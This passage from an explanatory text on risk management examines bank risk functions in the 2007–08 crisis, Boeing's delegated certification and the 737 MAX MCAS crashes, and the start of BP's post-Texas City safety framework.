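UBS relied on credit ratings and a short price history, and it reported its positions net of hedges. These practices seem to have caused its losses, but neither its history nor those of other banks that lost heavily can establish that, because banks that lost less may have done the same things.

Suppose 10 of a country's 40 large banks lose heavily in a crisis, and 9 of those 10 set their trading limits from only five years of data. An investigator who studies only those 10 will probably blame the short data. Whether the investigator is right depends on how many of the other 30 banks also used only five years of data.

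| | If most other banks used short data | If few other banks used short data |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy losers that used short data | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other banks that used short data | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Share of users that lost heavily | 25% (9 of 36) | 60% (9 of 15) |
| Share of non-users that lost heavily | 25% (1 of 4) | 4% (1 of 25) |

The investigator sees only the top row, which is the same in both columns. That row therefore can't show whether short data makes no difference, as in one column, or multiplies the risk by fifteen, as in the other.

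Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that in 2006, 96% of the large American banking companies they studied had a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole company. Almost every bank therefore had one, whether or not it got into trouble.

Comparing banks can help explain why some lost more than others, but the losses they had in common need a separate explanation. If every bank used data covering only a short period, for example, that might have hurt them all, but it could not explain why some lost more.

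### Eleven firms compared

The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of seven regulators from five countries, compared eleven of the largest banks and securities firms while the crisis was still going on. Its members included the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS. The group published its findings in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). It deliberately chose firms with a range of outcomes, sent them a long questionnaire, met their senior managers in November 2007, and added what it knew from routine supervision.

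At the firms that did better, top executives, business heads and risk staff shared information across the company. Some of these firms spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still affordable. At the firms that did worse, business lines made their own decisions about growth and hedging, some of which added to the risk.

The better firms also valued complex securities independently. Their own specialists examined the underlying loans. Once markets froze, these firms were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to see what price it fetched. The worse firms kept super-senior CDO tranches at or near face value while the mortgages beneath them deteriorated. Some relied passively on rating agencies, although they had sophisticated methods for judging credit risk in their other businesses.

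Control of funding also mattered. The firms that lost less charged each business for the cash it might need in a crisis, and some stayed out of CDO warehousing because the returns didn't justify the cash it might require. UBS's CDO desk, by contrast, could borrow on the same terms whatever it bought.

The firms that did better differed from the others in what managers looked at besides VaR, which most of the firms used as a main gauge. Most also told the supervisors that VaR had performed as expected. The better firms used several measures with different assumptions, sometimes including gross and net face value, and could quickly change an assumption such as how closely assets move together. This let them build stress scenarios around current conditions. Some of the firms in more trouble had assumed that super-senior tranches would be as stable as AAA corporate bonds had been, because both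 had the same rating.

The supervisors also found firms that had recognised the growing risks and accepted them. Better information alone would not have helped those firms.

The group cautioned that it had studied only eleven firms, that its findings were judgements based mainly on discussions, and that the turmoil had not ended. Bear Stearns collapsed within two weeks of publication and Lehman Brothers in September, so a ranking of firms at the end of 2007 might have looked different a year later.

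Hindsight may also have biased the findings, because the supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged the quality of each firm's internal discussions. Managers at a successful firm will tend to remember those discussions as frank and well informed, and an interviewer has little reason to doubt them. The group did not name the firms or publish scores, so outsiders can't check these judgments. The findings closely match what went wrong at UBS, but UBS's regulator helped write them, so the match is weaker confirmation than it would be if the findings were independent.

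### The Risk Management Index

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the hindsight problem by measuring risk functions from company filings. The final version of their study covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered 74. For each company and year they recorded six facts:

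- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- that person's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

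They combined the six into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among banks. The weights come from the data rather than the researchers' opinions. The index averages about 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

A risk officer's pay serves as a rough sign of influence, on the theory that a bank that listens to its risk officer will pay that person well. Companies disclose pay only for their top five executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume that a lower-ranked risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive.

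Their main outcome, which they call tail risk, is a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. This is a form of expected shortfall. In an ordinary year these losses are not catastrophic, but in 2007 and 2008 the worst days included those of the crisis.

Banks with a higher average index in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had 10.6% lower tail risk. Based on the published coefficients, that means an average loss of about 6.7% on the worst days instead of 7.5%. Its annual share return was about nine percentage points higher, and its return on assets was about half a percentage point higher. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of about 3% to 18% for the reduction in tail risk.

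The relationship is loose for individual banks. JPMorgan Chase (1.18) and Wells Fargo (1.27) scored high, and Citigroup (0.48), which needed a government rescue, scored low. But Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

It is also unclear how the stronger risk functions helped. An obvious explanation is that they kept banks out of risky mortgage securities. The 2010 draft reported this link, but in the final version it is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the index into parts, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with experienced and active board committees, and higher profits with well-paid risk officers.

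Banks with a higher index had better share returns only during the crisis, so the cost of a strong risk function is hard to defend in a good year.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk functions

As in the research on ERM, the link may arise because careful banks choose strong risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli took this possibility seriously, and some of their evidence supports it. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk apparently did not change after the crisis.

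Bias could also make risk functions look less useful than they are. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses tended to have a higher index, perhaps because they needed more protection.

The researchers compared each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010 to remove any permanent difference in culture. A rise of one standard deviation in the index preceded a 13% fall in tail risk the following year, versus 5% when they compared different banks. The 13% fall equals about 0.19 standard deviations of tail risk, whereas the 2010 draft reported 0.62. The draft used a different definition of tail risk and a shorter period, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests the estimated effect depends a good deal on such choices.

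A bank's culture can also change, for example when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli needed something that strengthened a bank's risk function without otherwise affecting its losses. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk functions had lower tail risk later, although the result is significant only at the 10% level.

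This method is limited because the peers' behaviour may reflect other influences on later losses. Banks of similar size face similar regulators, and a 1999 law changed what business they could do. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole relationship, which seems about right.

### When the law requires a risk committee

Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This provided a different test, since some banks adopted these arrangements because they had to rather than out of caution.

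*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 banks that had to create or upgrade a committee with 38 that already complied. Share volatility fell in both groups after the law, but it did not fall more at the 14 that had to change. A similar comparison for chief risk officers covered 4 banks that had to change and 19 that already complied, and the 4 became more volatile relative to the 19. This was probably because volatility at the 19 had risen more during the crisis and so had further to fall. The result disappears when the data from 2008 and 2009 are excluded.

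This study does not contradict the index, because it tests whether a bank has a risk officer, not whether the officer has any influence. It also covers the fairly calm years up to 2015, when a good risk function would have had little chance to show its value. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no fall in risk at banks that adopted a committee because the law required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members knew more about risk. Some other researchers have found that the committees required by Dodd-Frank did reduce risk.

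Banks that voluntarily adopt a strong risk function may simply be more careful, so the earlier objection still applies. But the contrast suggests that a regulator cannot obtain the benefits of a strong risk function by requiring its visible parts.

### Ratings of risk programmes in the collapse and the recovery

Standard & Poor's rates the whole risk management programme of some financial companies, including its culture, controls, models and preparation for new risks. These ratings cover much more than pay and committee meetings, but there is only weak evidence that they are a better guide to which firms would survive a crisis.

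*Enterprise Risk Management Program Quality* (Baxter, Bedard and colleagues, 2013) found no relation between the rating of a financial company's risk management programme and its share returns before or during the market collapse. In the rebound, higher-rated companies had higher returns. Perhaps good programmes helped them take advantage of the recovery. But the rebound comparison leaves out companies that failed in the collapse, because they had no later returns.

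McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, compared the April 2008 risk management ratings of 82 listed insurers with each insurer's market value relative to the book value of its assets. This ratio rose with the rating up to the middle of the five levels and then stopped rising. The lower three levels mostly reflect how well an insurer controls each risk separately, while the top two require it to coordinate risks across the company. That coordination is what distinguishes enterprise risk management (ERM), and it added no measurable value in this sample.

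| Study | During the collapse | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Stronger risk functions went with lower tail risk and higher returns | No separate test |
| Baxter and colleagues | No relation between rating and returns | Higher-rated companies had higher returns |
| McShane and colleagues | Value rose up to the middle rating, then levelled off | No test |

The insurance result conflicts with the supervisors' emphasis on sharing information across the firm, but it is too weak to overturn their view. Only five insurers had the top rating, and market value is an indirect measure of how well a company avoided losses. Standard & Poor's had predicted that insurers in the top two categories would lose less in "extremely adverse times", but market values in 2008 gave little support to that prediction.

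### What nearly every bank got wrong

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by a senior Bank of England official, calculates how rare such moves would be if daily changes followed a bell curve. A loss of 7.26 standard deviations would be expected about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, and a loss of 25 would take 6 × 10¹²⁴ times as long.

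The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. Suppose a model uses data from a calm period to estimate that daily price changes have a standard deviation of 0.2%, when the true figure is 1%. A 5% fall is then 25 standard deviations by the model's estimate but only 5 by the true figure. Extreme days are also much more common in real markets than under a bell curve. Anyone who had allowed even a one-in-a-billion chance that the model was wrong should have given up on it after the first 25-standard-deviation day.

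Goldman Sachs nevertheless made a record profit in 2007. So a bad model alone was not enough to make a bank fail, and using one doesn't explain which banks lost the most. Haldane gave three reasons why the errors were so widespread.

The first was disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the probability of rare disasters as they recede into the past. People judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they treat it as zero below some threshold. Models fitted to recent data also underestimate these probabilities. British regulators required banks to test themselves against a one-in-25-year recession. The worst annual fall in GDP in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year fall in records going back to 1857 was 3.8%.

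By the calculation behind the rule of three, a 25-year record has about a 36% chance of containing no such recession (0.96²⁵). Long records have a weakness too, since a Victorian recession may have little relevance to a modern economy. In this case the long record was the better guide, because British GDP fell by more than 4% in 2009.

Haldane's next reason was the connections between banks. A bank's safety depends on the firms that owe it money, and on the firms that owe those firms money. When Haldane's team recalculated VaR for large British banks assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the typical figure rose by about 40%. To foresee the full effects of Lehman's failure, a bank would have needed a map of the entire financial network. Even the authorities did not have one, and no internal risk function, however strong, could have supplied it.

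Finally, staff had little reason to produce alarming results. Some years before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had an incentive to run severe tests and show them to management, because in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is one anecdote, but the Senior Supervisors Group also heard that some firms had struggled to interest managers in scenarios with large price movements.

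Banks could have fixed some of these problems themselves. A risk officer with enough authority can insist on longer historical records and harsher scenarios, and can protect the people who run those scenarios. But it was up to governments to map the connections between financial institutions and to deal with the expectation that failing banks would be rescued.

### How much a strong risk function mattered

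A strong risk function probably reduced a bank's losses in 2007 and 2008, but not by much. In the crisis, the average share-price loss on the worst days was about twice the median for 1995 to 2010 (7.5% against 3.8%). Banks with a risk function one standard deviation stronger had losses about a tenth lower, and part of that difference may be because more cautious banks built stronger risk functions.

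There is better evidence that formal arrangements alone achieve little. Nearly every large American bank had a chief risk officer before the crisis, and the committees that Dodd-Frank required have not clearly reduced risk. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, argues that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk when it fits the bank's business model and culture. That condition is a substantial limitation, because the banks that most need a strong risk function are those with aggressive cultures, which probably make them less likely to listen to it.

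## Boeing's delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had authorised some Boeing engineers to judge on its behalf whether the company's designs met the safety rules. This gave them more power than a bank's chief risk officer, who can object to a decision but often cannot block it. Boeing also assessed risks with a method that sets the strictest limits for the worst outcomes, which avoided the main fault of the risk matrix.

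Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On each flight, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

### How a severity class sets the permitted risk

An airliner's manufacturer has to show that each possible failure is either tolerable or very unlikely. Its engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what could go wrong with each system and give each failure a severity class. The class sets the failure's maximum allowed probability. The engineers then estimate the actual probability, often with a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If the estimate is above the limit, they have to add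 a backup or change the design.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Events a year in a fleet flying 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Major | Reduced control, less backup or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
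| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

At the limit for catastrophic failures, this fleet would suffer a given failure once a century. The limit has to be that low because an airliner has many systems whose failure could cause a crash.

If engineers class a catastrophic failure as major, the rules permit it 10,000 times as often as they should. Estimating its probability carefully afterwards doesn't correct the mistake, because the engineers are comparing their estimate with the wrong limit.

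A manufacturer can't confirm the strictest limit from experience before an aircraft enters service. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one event per billion hours takes 3 billion event-free hours, or 300 years of flying by this fleet. So the manufacturer has to rely on a model of how the aircraft fails, which includes assumptions about what the pilots will do.

### MCAS and its single sensor

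The MAX is an updated version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, and tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing addressed the nose-up tendency partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

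The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but cannot regulate. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original MCAS worked. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

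The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, after flight tests revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further at those speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E of the software requirements, but Boeing's written safety analysis covered revision C, which applied only to high speeds.

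Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the danger of MCAS after the redesign. The 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure states that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots test it again in a simulator and concluded that the severity class was unchanged. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the pilot test but not the analysis of what might trigger MCAS.

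Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. For rarer conditions outside normal flight it used the hazardous class, with a limit of one in 10 million, but it also counted the small chance of being in those conditions:

1/1,000 (chance of being in those conditions) × 1/10,000 (chance of the failure) = 1/10,000,000

The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

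Boeing also missed the single-sensor failure because it concentrated on the worst case. In its analysis of the whole aircraft, it considered one sensor failing completely while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made false readings from one sensor potentially deadly on their own. If each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, so a failure of the one sensor MCAS is using is about 100,000 times more likely.

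### Four seconds to respond

The major rating depended on the pilots. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing made four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements.
- They would need no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

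In practice, "immediately" meant within about four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without trouble.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these response times. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer times, even for events they expected. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

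Boeing was asking pilots to be extremely reliable. The crash rate is the chance per hour that MCAS activates wrongly multiplied by the fraction of crews who fail to respond correctly. If MCAS activates wrongly once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a failure classed as major, then keeping crashes to one in a billion hours requires that no more than 1 crew in 10,000 fail. If 1 crew in 100 fails instead, the rate rises to one crash per 10 million hours, or one a year in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year.

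Showing that no more than one crew in 10,000 would fail takes about 30,000 correct responses in a row, by the rule of three, which is more than any manufacturer could test in a simulator. Comparing the two sensors would have reduced the risk much more easily. Under Boeing's own instructions for safe design, engineers were supposed to try eliminating a hazard, or protecting against it through the design, before relying on pilots.

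The simulator tests also left out much of what made the failure confusing, because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

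Crews on three flights faced this combination, and two of the flights crashed. The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before a different crew lost control. The Ethiopian crew also cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and needed constant force to hold the nose up. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS activated once more.

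The airlines may share some blame. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs, supposedly of the sensor repair, that showed a different aircraft, and the previous crew did not report using the cutout switches. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on 737s, although both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000. Better maintenance or a more experienced crew might have prevented one of the crashes. But Boeing sold the MAX around the world, and assumptions about pilots have to hold for the crews who will fly the aircraft.

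### Acting for the regulator on Boeing's payroll

Under delegated oversight, a regulator authorises a company's own employees to make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. The FAA's version for companies is called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's authorised unit. The members who made findings were Boeing employees, so Boeing paid them and managed their careers, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they judged Boeing's work.

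The FAA office overseeing the unit had 45 people, one for every 33 people in the unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they also had to review the work the FAA had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job.

The FAA kept the power to decide which rules applied to the MAX, reserve any finding for itself, and audit Boeing's unit. It initially let the unit approve about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would demonstrate compliance, and later delegated more. It also delegated the safety documents related to MCAS, after first keeping them for itself. The international reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the FAA's engineers would also have needed a clear description of MCAS,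 and Boeing had spread the details over several documents.

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey may overstate the problem if people with complaints were more likely to answer, but Boeing ran it itself, and FAA staff who interviewed members of the unit also made a formal finding about undue pressure. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues.

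Boeing was under commercial pressure from the competing Airbus A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and they wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the MAX. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to this plan.

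### Warnings that stopped inside Boeing

People inside Boeing noticed both critical faults in MCAS. In 2015, an authorised representative asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

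Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. That scenario closely resembles what happened on the Lion Air flight.

Four authorised representatives knew about the test pilot who had needed more than ten seconds, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One also knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. The alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. The committee acknowledged that some of these omissions did not break FAA rules, so better compliance alone would not have brought all of this information to the FAA.

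Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact with FAA engineers. Unit members had to try to resolve any difficulty within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to file a summary of the conversation.

The information also did not reach senior managers at Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. Teal had relied on the advice of engineers who did not formally report to him. Within hours of Teal's approval, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual.

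The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (DOT OIG, 2021). The audit also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent.

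### The months between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described what a false sensor reading might do. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including leaving the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on new software.

The following month, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. If the fleet flew 10 million hours a year for 30 years, that would be one accident per 20 million hours, which is 50 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

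The FAA still let the aircraft fly, and its reasoning is clearer if the estimate is applied only to the period before a fix. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it compares the risk during that period with its guideline for acceptable risk. Suppose that in late 2018 the fleet flew a tenth of its eventual hours and that the fix would take six months. The MAX would fly 500,000 hours before the fix, with 500,000 ÷ 20 million = 0.025 expected accidents, or a 1-in-40 chance of another crash. Officials had to weigh that against grounding a new aircraft while the crash was still being investigated. One crew had already survived the failure by using the cutout switches, so it was reasonable to hope that informed crews would do the same.

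But a 1-in-40 chance of losing another airliner full of people is high by aviation standards. The second crash came little more than four months after the first, which makes it more likely that the real risk was higher than that.

The FAA's temporary remedy also relied on pilots, whose responses Boeing had already misjudged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited an earlier remedy that relied on pilots. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks if a certain horn sounded. When the horn later went off in a major American airline's 737 with an FAA inspector in the cockpit, the crew did not put on their masks. Some of the reviewers suggested that after a fatal accident the FAA should consider cutting the risk it accepts during a repair period to 10% to 25% of the normal amount.

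### The case for delegation

Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work. A manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and certifying an airliner produces an enormous amount of documentation. To replace Boeing's unit, the FAA would have had to hire hundreds of specialists, probably many from Boeing, and keep their knowledge current.

Delegation also has a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with helping to achieve a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a U.S. airline in more than ten years. This record is strong evidence that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but weaker evidence that delegation works for a new and unfamiliar feature, because most of the flights were on aircraft whose designs had already been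 in service for years.

Keeping a decision inside the FAA doesn't guarantee that the agency will follow its experts' advice either. FAA managers overruled their own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The international reviewers thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays well informed and involved. That seems right for familiar work, but staying informed is harder when something is new. The FAA depended on Boeing to point out what was new, and Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small addition. The FAA could have reduced this dependence by setting its own criteria for what counts as new, as some foreign regulators do. AI developers that assess their own models may face a conflict of interest similar to Boeing's.

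### Certifying a design and certifying each aircraft

Before Boeing can deliver an airliner, it needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The MCAS fault was in the design, so even a perfectly built MAX had it, and inspecting finished aircraft would not have revealed it.

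The main reform after the crashes was Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA a say in who may act on its behalf, and prohibits managers from interfering with those people.

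Problems with independence continued. HSToday reported that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure on unit members. That is small for a company of Boeing's size, although the new law allows larger penalties. The trade publication World of Aviation later reported that the FAA was alarmed by the results of a further investigation so soon after the law, and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit.

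The law also required an outside review, which produced the ODA Expert Panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions. It made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

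By then a production fault had caused another serious Boeing accident. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had opened the plug during a repair and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. In October 2024, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged those processes ineffective. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

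The FAA itself issued the airworthiness certificate for that aircraft, having taken this task back from Boeing's authorised unit for the MAX in 2019. This did not prevent the accident, probably because a final inspection is unlikely to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall. To catch this kind of mistake, someone has to check the work while it is still visible, or notice that the factory has no record of the repair.

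The FAA began returning this authority in September 2025, when its inspectors and Boeing's unit started taking turns certifying some new aircraft. On 20 July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority in full for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA had compared the two sets of results for eight months and found them similar.

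The comparison is reassuring about common defects but not about rare ones. If FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit both overlook the same hidden fault, their results will still agree. Even if they examined 400 aircraft and missed no dangerous defect, by the rule of three such a defect could still be present in up to about one aircraft in 133. A better argument for the decision is that it frees FAA inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, as the FAA intends them to do. Inspectors at that stage might have noticed the door plug.

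It is too early to tell how well this works. In November 2026 the German aviation site airliners.de reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general had announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*). It will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers.

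### The four questions applied to Boeing

Boeing's hazard assessment included unwanted MCAS activation, and its employees asked about both MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation years before the crashes. But Boeing did not combine these into one scenario, in which a sensor fails, several alerts go off and MCAS keeps activating while the crew tries to understand what is happening.

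Boeing misjudged the size of the risk, and it could have known this at the time because its own simulator test contradicted the assumption behind its severity class. UBS at least had several years of calm prices to support its estimate. The established process made Boeing's mistake easier to make, because FAA guidance endorsed the assumptions about pilots and did not require Boeing to test them with all the alerts sounding.

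Engineers' doubts did not reach the project's chief engineer, and authorised representatives did not pass them to the FAA. The representatives' job was to act for the regulator, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. They had more formal power than a bank's risk controllers, but when they had to use it, they were similarly dependent on the company they were overseeing.

Before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, nobody with authority had an accurate estimate of the risk. After the crash, the FAA had an estimate alarming enough to act on and the power to ground the aircraft, but it chose to warn pilots while Boeing prepared the new software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

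## BP's risk management and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

BP had five years to learn from one disaster before the next, while Boeing had less than five months between its two crashes. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and the company responded by building a framework for preventing major accidents. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, off Louisiana, and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

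### What BP built after Texas City

In 2007, a panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported on BP's American refineries. It found that BP had taken declining injury rates as a sign of good process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and major releases. Process safety needs separate attention because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't stop a tower from being overfilled with fuel.

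BP's main response was the Operating Management System (OMS), which began replacing an older safety system in 2008. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, describes OMS as considerably more rigorous than its predecessor. Each operation had to update its risk register every year, compare its practices with company standards, and check whether its layers of protection were adequate.

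BP also recognised that ordinary risk management handled rare, severe events badly, so it created a separate Major Accident Risk process. Managers had to list the major accidents their operation could have, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and show that the total risk was falling. For offshore operations, the list included blowouts, which are uncontrolled flows of oil or gas from a well. The process was better designed for tail risks than the risk matrix, and BP had documented it almost two years before the disaster.

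### How far the framework reached Macondo

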